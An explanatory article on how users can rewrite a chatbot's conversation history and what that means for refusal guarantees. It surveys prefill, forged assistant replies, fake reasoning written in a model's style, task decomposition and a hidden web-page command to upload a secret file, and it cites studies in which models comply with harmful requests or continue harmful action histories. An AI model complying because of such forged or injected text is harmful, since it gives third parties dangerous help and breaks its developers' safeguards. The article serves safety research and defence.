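# Safety guarantees when users can rewrite a chatbot's conversation history

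## How a conversation reaches the model and who can change it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is software built around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model keeps no memory of a chat between messages. With every new message, the software gives it the whole conversation again as text, and the model generates the next reply. This makes the chatbot seem to remember what was said earlier. The earlier messages sent with the newest one are called the conversation history.

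Whoever supplies that history can often change it. They can invent a reply the model never gave, delete a refusal, write the start of the next answer, or regenerate an answer until they get one they like. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. How well that training holds up after a user rewrites the conversation is partly an engineering problem and partly a question of who is responsible for the result. The parties are the provider, which supplies the model; the deployer, which builds a product on it; and the user, who talks to that product. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

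### From the screen to the model

OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* uses a knock-knock joke as its example. A person types "knock knock", the chatbot answers "Who's there?" and the person types "Orange." The next reply only makes sense if all three messages reach the model.

The software first turns the messages into a list. Each entry holds a message's text and a role, which names the text's purported author. In the joke, the roles run user, assistant, user. There is also a system role for standing instructions about how the model should behave, which the deployer usually writes, and a tool role for the results of searches or programs that the model has called. In OpenAI's interface, instructions under the system role take precedence over those under the user role. The company's reference describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model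 in previous interactions". The model's authorship is only presumed because the sender fills in the role.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the list of labelled messages must first be turned into one string. A chat template does this using a fixed format with special marker tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many freely downloadable models, shows the same three-message chat in the formats of two models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. The format for Zephyr-7B puts a marker naming the speaker before every message and an end marker after it. The format for Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps only the user's messages in a pair of markers. The assistant's reply goes between the user's messages and is followed by an end marker.

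In the Zephyr format, the joke becomes a string that starts with a marker opening a user turn, followed by "knock knock", an end marker, a marker opening an assistant turn, "Who's there?", and so on through "Orange." The software then adds a marker that opens a new assistant turn. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the process until it picks an end marker. The result is likely to be "Orange who?" Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves out the last opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

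### Why the model has no record of what it said

When the model generates "Orange who?", it receives the earlier reply "Who's there?" as input, just as it receives the user's words. A marker in front of the reply gives its role, but nothing in the string records whether this model wrote it, another model did, or a developer typed it in. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to the programming interface for Claude, tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and its sample code includes one written by hand.

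Ordinary products routinely rely on this. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lets users regenerate a reply with a different model while keeping the conversation so far (GitHub, 2025), so the new model continues from replies that another one wrote. When OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, people's old chats continued with newer models, and OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warned only that outputs might differ. Features sold as "memory" work in much the same way, since they typically store notes and add them to the text.

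In many systems, the client, meaning the app or program that contacts the provider, stores the conversation history between messages. A stateless API is a programming interface that keeps no memory between requests, so the client sends the whole history each time. Anthropic's interface works this way by default, and OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Mark Russinovich, a senior security executive at Microsoft, writes in *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* that most providers chose this design for scalability. When servers store no history, any free machine can handle any request.

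In March 2025, OpenAI began offering to store the conversation history on its own servers, and Google later did the same. Techzine's *Google Interactions API makes AI agents faster and more efficient* calls this shift fundamental. But storage is optional, and both OpenAI and Google's *Interactions API* still let developers send the full history themselves. Storage also doesn't give the model a memory of its own. The model has to process all the earlier tokens again at every turn, so OpenAI charges for them each time, even when its own server supplied them.

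### Refusal training and jailbreaks

After its first round of training, a model would continue a request for dangerous instructions about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. The provider shows the model example conversations in which the assistant refuses such a request, or scores the model's own attempts and adjusts it towards the ones that scored well. This training changes the model's probabilities rather than adding a rule for a separate component to look up. After a harmful request and the marker for a new assistant turn, the words that begin a refusal become much more likely than the words that begin an answer. Providers usually add other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as protections "trained into the model", together with real-time checks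 and monitoring, and says they sometimes interfere with legitimate requests.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what refusal training should prevent. Someone who edits the conversation history can do this with a short, unremarkable final message, because the earlier turns make the model more likely to comply. Microsoft notes that people usually picture a jailbreak as an elaborately worded message or a computationally intensive search for a string that confuses the model. Russinovich objects that many systems concentrate their safety training on what the user has just typed and accept the rest of the conversation with minimal checking. Since the probability of a refusal depends on the whole string, much of the text that affects it is left unprotected.

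### Who can change what

How much of the string a person controls depends on how they reach the model. The last row of the table below covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the models) so that anyone can download and run them.

| Who | Their own messages | The model's earlier replies | The start of the next reply | Instructions, template and model |
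|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using a chat window | Can edit and resend them, within limits that vary by product | Can regenerate them or branch off earlier; usually cannot rewrite them | No control | Can sometimes switch models; the deployer controls most of the rest |
| Someone using an app with editable replies | Can usually edit them | Can rewrite them | Depends on the app | The deployer controls most of it |
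| A developer calling an API | Full control | Can write, alter, delete or reorder them | Can write it on models that allow this | Writes the system message and picks the model; the provider applies the template |
| Someone running an open-weight model | Full control | Full control | Full control | Full control, down to the model itself |

Users have two main tools in the chat window, regeneration and branching. Regeneration asks for a new answer to the same history and discards the old one. Branching starts a new line of conversation from an edited or regenerated earlier turn. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5 told users they could edit any of their own messages, retry any reply and open a new chat from an earlier point. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat* describes a similar system for a business chatbot, in which editing a sent message starts a branch and the original wording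 stays available on the old one.

ChatGPT's editing features change over time, so it would be unwise to base a safety argument on the current ones. OpenAI's later help page, for GPT-6, covers the choice of model and no longer describes editing. On the company's forum, users in the undated thread *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* protested that they could suddenly edit only their latest message. The complaint in *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, also undated, is that going back to another version of a message now means opening a separate chat.

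Still, none of these controls lets users write an ordinary reply and pass it off as the model's. (ChatGPT does let people edit drafts that it sets apart in "writing blocks", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index.) Users can discard a refusal and continue from an answer they like better, but every reply in the resulting history came from a model.

Character apps, where people role-play with an invented persona, often also let users edit the bot's messages. On Character.AI, a user can do this by tapping the message, as TechIssuesToday's *Why Character AI's edit button goes missing sometimes* explains. If an app puts the new wording into the history, the model receives a forged assistant message, which is text labelled as the model's earlier reply that the model did not write.

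Developers don't need an edit button because their own programs compose the list of messages sent to the model, but they face two limits. First, reasoning models return a reasoning block, which contains the model's working. OpenAI encrypts this block by default, so the client can pass it back but cannot read it. Second, some providers no longer accept a prefill, which is text that the developer places at the start of the model's current answer for the model to continue. Anthropic accepts one only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. Storing a conversation on the provider's side does not necessarily stop developers from writing its history, since OpenAI lets them fill a new stored conversation with their own messages, up to 20 at a time.

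Chat users can also easily gain a developer's control over earlier turns. They can usually open a developer account with the same provider. A deployer that stores the history in the user's browser and forwards whatever the browser sends back also gives users this control, perhaps without noticing.

Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the string itself. They can change the template, drop the markers, or use a standard setting in Hugging Face's software that removes the end marker from the last message so that the model continues it. This setting also works on the field that holds a model's reasoning. Microsoft concedes that history tampering is hard to address completely in open-weight models, because people with access to the system can manipulate its inputs freely.

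### The user and the outsider

All four of these people are changing their own conversation, but an outsider can also tamper with somebody else's. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists this as a separate technique called *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*. The adversary deletes or edits a victim's messages, or creates new threads, to hide traces of earlier malicious activity. This requires the victim's login tokens or direct access to the victim's chat interface. The victim may not notice, because many chat interfaces load the history only when they are opened.

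An outsider who tampers with a conversation by breaking into the user's account is a serious but fairly conventional problem. The user is the injured party, and protecting the account protects the user. Better passwords don't help when the user does the tampering, because the person trying to get around the model's training already has legitimate access. Any harm then falls on third parties or on the user. The discussion below covers tampering by users.

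### Ordinary reasons to edit a history

Plenty of history editing is unrelated to jailbreaks, and providers document much of it themselves. For example, when developers need replies in a certain style, the simplest method is often to write a few exchanges in which the assistant already answers that way and let the model continue the pattern. CharSnap, a small character-chat service, has its bot creators write example messages that set the tone of later replies.

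Prefills serve a similar purpose for output formats. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended starting the reply with a curly bracket so that the model would produce structured data without a preamble. Starting it with a character's name helped the model stay in character during a long role-play. The company's current guide has a simpler example, a multiple-choice question with three options for the Latin word for ant. The developer writes the answer up to the bracket before the letter, and the model supplies one token, "C".

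Fiction writers edit often. In the forum thread about ChatGPT's edit button, one user who builds imaginary worlds said they often change details and then have to go back to an earlier point in the story and continue from there. Others edit to repair misunderstandings. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) suggests editing to fix typos, add context without starting over, and test which phrasing works best.

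Security testers also need to be able to rewrite the conversation history, because they can only measure how a model behaves on a forged history by sending it one. Microsoft built its own history-forging attack into PyRIT, a free toolkit for red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weak points).

A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one request, a limit that developers call the context window. According to OpenAI, the window for GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT was about 16,000 tokens for free users and 128,000 for Pro subscribers. A long enough conversation exceeds either limit. Opper, a platform for developers, suggests keeping the system message and the most recent turns and dropping the rest, or summarising the older turns in a single assistant message. That summary then goes to the model under the assistant label, although the model never gave it as a reply.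 In form it is a forged assistant message, so a provider that rejected every history containing one would break a lot of legitimate software.

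## What a refusal guarantee covers

A claim that a model refuses harmful requests can mean several things, depending on which conversations it covers. Suppose a model receives a history H followed by a request x. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the same input can lead to different answers. Let p(H, x) be the probability that the answer is harmful, according to some agreed judge. A guarantee is then a promise that p(H, x) stays below a small limit, and the important question is which histories count. There are three natural choices:

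1. The average promise: p(H, x) is small on average over ordinary conversations.
2. The reachable-history promise: p(H, x) is small for every reachable history, meaning every history that could arise with the model really producing all the assistant messages. The user can type anything.
3. The any-history promise: p(H, x) is small for every history that anyone can write, including forged replies. If the start of the current answer counts as part of H, this covers prefills too.

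Each promise is stronger than the one above it. An average of 0.1% still allows one conversation in 500 to have a 50% chance of ending in a harmful answer, and attackers will look for those conversations. A model can meet the reachable-history promise without meeting the any-history promise. For example, a model that refuses early in every dangerous conversation never writes the first half of a set of harmful instructions, but it may write the second half if a user forges the first.

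The word "reachable" is useful only with a probability cutoff. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could produce almost any text. The definition might cover only replies that the model would give at least once in a million attempts. Even then, a user who keeps regenerating could get a reply below the cutoff, because each attempt is another chance at one.

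### What a clean test can support

Ordinary testing can support the average promise. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 relevant conversations independently and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)^1000, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That bound is not especially comforting for a popular product, since it would allow up to 3,000 harmful answers per million conversations. In general, when no test fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean conversations.

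This bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. A second model could behave identically on every conversation in that distribution, give a harmful answer after every forged history, and still get the same perfect score. Sampling more conversations from the same distribution wouldn't distinguish the two models. The tester could sample forged histories instead, but would then have to choose a distribution of forgeries, and attackers don't pick their forgeries at random.

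A low failure rate per turn can also add up to a much higher rate per conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety training for long conversations, gives lower and upper bounds on the rate per conversation. If every turn has at least a 0.3% chance of a first failure, a 20-turn conversation has at least a 5.8% chance of containing one. The upper bound is the sum of the per-turn risks, averaged over histories that the model itself generates. The paper also warns that safety training may fail on histories that the training data did not cover.

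A model's behaviour at the start of a conversation does not reliably predict its behaviour later. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found this in three open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, which gave safe responses 85–100% of the time on the first turn, about what single-message benchmarks would suggest.

Many multi-turn benchmarks use short dialogues written or collected in advance. If a dialogue predates the tested model, its assistant turns can't be that model's replies. Such benchmarks therefore test neither malicious forgeries nor the model's own conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes newer tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users respond to the model's answers.

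Testing can find a counterexample to the reachable-history or any-history promise, but only a mathematical argument could rule out every counterexample. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token messages. A failed search by skilled attackers is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how skilled they were and how long they searched.

### A theoretical limit

The best-known mathematical argument to the contrary is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. Their proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before any input, the ill-behaved source has a weight of α, which may be tiny. Input then shifts the weights much as evidence shifts the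 odds between two hypotheses. Text that the ill-behaved source was more likely to write than the well-behaved one raises the ill-behaved source's weight, and the model's output becomes more like that source's.

The main theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), the ill-behaved source's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
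- The two sources remain distinguishable. However much text the ill-behaved source has already written, its next sentence still favours it over the well-behaved one by more than β on average, measured as a difference in log probability. Each such sentence therefore multiplies the ill-behaved source's odds by roughly e^β.

Given these, for any small tolerance ε, there is a prompt that pushes the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

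(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Safety training that makes the ill-behaved source rarer increases the required prompt length only logarithmically. If β is 5, making the source a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences. Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama models suggested values of 18–30 for log(1/α) and 5–20 for β. With ε set at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of about one to seven sentences.

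When the conversation history is unaltered, the model's replies make an attack harder. A refusal is the kind of text that the well-behaved source would produce, so leaving it in the history strengthens that source. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can still make the model misbehave, but the amount of text guaranteed to be enough grows with the length of the model's replies. They estimate that each sentence from the model requires another 1.5 to 3 from the user. A user who deletes the refusals no longer has to outweigh them, and a forged harmful reply strengthens the ill-behaved source just as a harmful user message would.

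It is unclear whether real models meet the assumptions. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts on paper, but it is more demanding to assume that one part behaves badly after every possible prompt. Nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used copies of Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, as stand-ins. They trained the copies to show unwanted traits such as disagreeableness, then fed text from the disagreeable copy to the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what their fitted curve predicted, and a default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

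This supports the mechanism, but being disagreeable is very different from explaining how to make a weapon. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence, so it doesn't cover a model that starts badly and then corrects itself. It applies to the model alone, without outside filters.

The theorem also implies that a model that refused after every possible history could not contain an ill-behaved source meeting the three assumptions. So it doesn't rule out the any-history promise, but training would have to eliminate such a source, because making it rarer isn't enough. Current methods may not do this. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without alignment training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour less likely but also easier to single out with a prompt.

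### Certificates for conversations

Some researchers have tried to replace test scores with certificates. A certificate is a bound on the failure rate for a precisely defined set of conversations, so which conversations the set includes matters as much as how low the bound is.

*Lumos* (2025), a system for writing and checking such definitions, includes one for three-turn conversations about harmful topics. The questions form a network, with links between similar ones. The tester picks a random starting question and follows the links, and the model answers each question with its own earlier replies in context. A judge scores 1,000 of these conversations, and a standard statistical method gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. A second version picks each new question according to whether the model complied with the current one. The published network has seven questions and eight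 links, which allow only 22 different sequences of three questions. If the model failed in none of the 1,000 conversations, the result would support the 0.3% figure from above, but only for those 22 sequences and the replies that the model gives during them.

For each prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) computes firm bounds on the probability that the model breaks a given rule, so this step has no sampling error. It then draws 300 prompts from a stated distribution and estimates how many of them are risky. For all five models tested, at least 42% of the prompts in an adversarial privacy set were risky, with 95% confidence. Because a forged history is also a string, a method like this could in principle bound p(H, x) for a particular forgery, but checking forgeries one at a time could never cover them all.

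Plain sampling may never encounter very rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this by sampling from a different distribution and reweighting the results. It covers only single questions, and it notes that an extension to conversations would need a model of how users respond to each answer. Any average over conversations also depends on assumptions about what users do, so a certificate that assumes they never edit the history doesn't apply to users who edit it.

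*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a worst-case guarantee. Its target is the lowest probability, across all attackers of a given strength, that a conversation stays safe for k turns. The attacker chooses each message after seeing the conversation so far, and the model writes each reply. Multiplying the per-turn guarantees gives a weak result, since 95% per turn shrinks to 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50.

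To get a stronger guarantee, Liu and colleagues group similar conversation states into clusters and calculate the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving between clusters. In their worked example, this raises the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 turns from 12% to 24%. They also prove that simple multiplication is exact for some systems, so the method can improve the guarantee only when the conversations have some helpful structure. In their experiments they estimated that structure by sampling, so the certificate depends on how accurate those estimates are.

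The guarantee also assumes very weak attackers, who in the experiments could change a reference message by up to five characters. Liu and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack, which gradually leads the model towards harmful content, on six models from 2024 and earlier. In the reported comparisons, the models stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the certified minimum, but the guarantee does not formally cover that attack. It doesn't cover forged assistant messages either, because the definition requires the model to write its own replies.

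### What companies promise and test

Companies report their safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Their main claims about jailbreaks tend to be comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable, but says the company does not expect its classifiers, the filters around the model, to be perfectly robust. Neither card's statements give an upper bound on p(H, x).

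OpenAI tests the model without those outside safeguards, first on a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. Half come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training, which gives some evidence that the model has learned more than how to spot familiar attacks. Other attackers hold whole conversations and adjust to the model's answers, searching through the histories they can reach this way. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, a much stricter standard than an average over attempts. The card's section on jailbreaks describes no test with forged replies or prefills. In its discussion of alignment, a separate topic, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

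Anthropic tests more kinds of edited history. Its basic test of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, sends single harmful requests in seven languages. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time in Anthropic's chat app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. In multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user who follows a written persona and set of tactics.

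Another test of Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, closely resembles what a persistent user can do in a chat window. An AI attacker gets 400 calls to the model, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can rewind to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5. Rewinding discards replies but doesn't forge any, so the test still explores histories that a user could reach by chatting with the model.

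Anthropic also tests forged assistant messages, which it calls "full-turn prefill". In a broad audit of about 4,100 sessions, an AI investigator can insert harmful turns as if the model had written them, and a judge then scores how badly the model behaves. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was fairly easy to beat, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in June, described it as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. In some of the later sessions, the investigator also forged the model's reasoning, which paying customers cannot do.

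These results do test behaviour outside the reachable set, but they are hard to convert into a guarantee. The score measures severity on a scale up to 10, not how often attacks succeed. The investigator decides when and how to forge a reply, so the sessions aren't a random sample of what an attacker would do. Anthropic says the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. It also acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions, which it calls an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

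Even the any-history promise would not rule out harm from combining several allowed answers, because p(H, x) concerns one answer at a time. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers split a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model the overall aim. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing pieces, although none of Fable's answers was a failure under Anthropic's rules.

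## Why models act on words they did not write

A model that refuses a request in an ordinary conversation may comply if the conversation history is forged. Researchers have three main explanations: models tend to continue whatever text they receive, refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and models identify speakers partly by their writing style. The explanations overlap, but each fits some kinds of tampering better than others, and this affects which defences are likely to work.

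### Continuation pressure

When a model answers a request x after a history H, its probability of writing a particular answer y is the product of its probabilities for each token:

P(y | H, x) = P(y₁ | H, x) × P(y₂ | H, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | H, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". H appears in every term, so a forged reply in the history can affect every word of the answer.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 conversations that all end with the same harmful request. The assistant refuses in 9,900 of them and complies in 100, or 1%. It had already agreed to a similar request in 66 of the 100 conversations that end in compliance, but in only 198 of the 9,900 that end in refusal. So of the 264 conversations with an earlier agreement, 66, or 25%, end in compliance. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would comply 1% of the time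 overall, but 25% of the time after an earlier agreement. If a second agreement were equally strong evidence, the model would comply 92% of the time after two.

The pattern makes sense in genuine conversations, since an assistant that has just helped with something will probably help again. Earlier agreements are also rare, appearing in under 3% of the genuine conversations in the example. But a user who can forge an earlier agreement gets the 25% chance every time.

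Current models vary a lot in how they respond to a harmful history. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 of them on 100 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and academic integrity. Each scenario describes three recent harmful actions, and the model must choose the next action from two safe and two harmful options. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful option. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful option in 76% of scenarios, although reordering the options reduced this to 47%.

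Rodríguez Salgado then added one sentence to the system message, telling the model to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour. The four models that had never chosen a harmful option now did so in 91–98% of scenarios. When the earlier actions were safe, the sentence had little effect, and no model chose harmful options more than 8% of the time. So these four models often chose harmful options only when a harmful history was combined with an instruction that is harmless by itself.

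The number of harmful actions in the history also mattered. With the extra sentence, one harmful action among the three raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or below with one harmful action but rose to 76% with two.

Surprisingly, the smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose harmful options less often. With the extra sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose them 14% of the time and GPT-5.4 nano 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that more capable models are better at picking up a pattern from examples. They may also just be better at following system instructions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also describes the earlier actions in the user's message instead of placing them under the assistant role, so it is evidence about continuation pressure in general and only indirect evidence about forged replies.

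Continuation pressure may also help explain why the models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* became less safe after the first turn. The paper suggests that concessions in the history made further ones more likely. But the simulated user kept pushing throughout, and that persistence may explain part of the decline.

There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024). They took harmful requests that ended with a phrase inviting the model to continue, and found that the attacks succeeded much more often when they moved that phrase from inside the user's message to just after it. They then switched off some of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.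 They called heads "safety heads" if switching them off made the attacks succeed more often, and "continuation heads" if it made the attacks succeed less often.

Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. In the Llama model, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 16% to 4%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%. This supports the idea that refusal and continuation compete inside the model, and that a small change to the text can change which one prevails. The labels describe only the heads' effect on the success rate, so "continuation heads" may have other functions.

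### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mostly changed how a model's answers began and had less effect on the likelihood of harmful text later in an answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, models released in 2023 and 2024. The chat version of Llama began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The researchers put similar phrases at the start of answers from the base models, the versions without alignment training. Base Llama gave harmful answers 69% of the time without an added opening, but 2% of the time when its answer opened with an apology and the start of a refusal. For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85%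 to 1%. The base models could already complete a refusal, so alignment training could make a model look safe just by teaching it to start one.

To check whether real training had taken this shortcut, the team compared each aligned model with its base model, token by token. They used 330 harmful requests, paired with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position, they gave both models the request and the harmful answer so far, then measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

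KL = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. In a simplified case, the next token either starts a refusal or doesn't. If the base model gives refusal a 10% probability and the aligned model gives it 95%, the divergence is about 2.0. If the probabilities are 50% and 52%, it is about 0.0008.

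The aligned models diverged from their base models much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Given part of a harmful answer, they predicted the rest much as their base models did. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by prefilling the first tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens.

They trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals don't normally begin them with half a harmful answer. Training that scores the model's own answers also rarely covers this case. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training doesn't penalize what it would have written next.

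Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a model less when the model already predicts the correct token well. If the model gives that token a probability of p, the adjustment to the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 when p is 5% and 0.01 when p is 99%. A base model gives the first words of a refusal a low probability but predicts the words after them fairly well, so most of the training signal falls on the opening.

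Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave a fairly strong training signal. The argument therefore helps explain why alignment is shallower than it could be, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Lyu and colleagues also show that the weakness extends beyond the first few tokens. They let an answer begin as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point and asked the model to continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it, a model from 2024, then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. A long refusal before the insertion did little to prevent this. Qi and colleagues found that training models to recover from harmful openings made them more robust, but models also need to recover from harmful text that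 appears later.

Newer measurements suggest that the depth of alignment depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers in three models. Between positions 20 and 100, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers suppressed these tokens by an average of 3.3. Introducing the training examples in stages raised the average to 9.0. Outsiders can't easily repeat such measurements on the leading closed models, because comparing a model with its base version requires access to both.

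A model with shallow alignment can still track, to some extent, whether its answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker for a new assistant turn partway through answers and examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the activations at that marker, and it was more accurate when the marker came later in the answer. The same signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. The information is therefore present in the model, but it has too little influence on the next word.

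Refusal training can also affect much more than stock phrases. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that a model's preference for harmless tasks affects its predictions of what the user will write, even though the assistant isn't speaking there. The preference was small or close to zero in base models, and it grew with model size. A change to only the assistant's opening words would not produce this result, but the result does not show that the preference is strong enough to withstand a forged history.

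### Role confusion

A model should identify the source of each piece of text by the role markers around it, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that writing style can matter more. In a prompt injection attack, text from a less trusted source gains the authority of a more trusted one, as when an AI system treats hidden commands in a web page as the user's. Ye and colleagues attribute such attacks to role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as belonging to the role it sounds like.

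To measure this, they built role probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations at a token and estimate the probability that the token belongs to each role. Ordinary chats would be poor training data because text with a user marker also tends to sound like a user, so the probe could learn either the marker or the style.

Ye and colleagues separated the effect of the role markers from the effect of the words by wrapping each of 250 passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Each passage has the same words under every role, so a probe trained on the 1,250 resulting sequences can distinguish the roles only by how the markers change the activations. The team added random filler where necessary so that the probe could not infer a passage's role from its position, and they left the activations at the markers themselves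 out of the training data.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, using a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the tokens in the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With no markers, the average was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the average was again 85%, and the probe assigned the same tokens only a 2% probability of being user text.

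The probe had learned only the effect of markers, so text that sounds like reasoning must produce much the same internal pattern as a reasoning marker. Other roles gave similar results. In 200 conversations across four open-weight models, user-written text placed inside tool markers still scored 76–88% as user text.

This suggests that a user could pass off their own writing as the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this by having another model write fake reasoning that imitated the target model's style and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They put the request and the fake reasoning in a single user message and made one attempt per request. The targets were six OpenAI models from 2025 running at maximum reasoning effort: o4-mini, two gpt-oss models and three versions of GPT-5. On 313 harmful requests, the models complied at most 4% of the time without the fake reasoning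 and about 60% of the time with it. The rate with fake reasoning was above 80% for o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. Three models from other companies complied 74–92% of the time.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Plausible justifications worked 63% of the time, and absurd ones, based on things like the user's clothes or the time of day, worked 60% of the time. Style mattered much more. Rewriting the forgeries in plainer language while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. If the forgeries worked by persuading the model, plausible justifications should have had a clearer advantage over absurd ones, and the plain versions should have worked almost as often as the originals.

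The probes could also predict which attacks would succeed before the model wrote anything. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half in the original style and half in plain language, by how strongly the forged text registered as reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% of the time in the highest. The team found a similar pattern in 1,000 attacks in which a web page contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command was always the same, but the text around it attributed it to the user, a tool or another source. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as user text.

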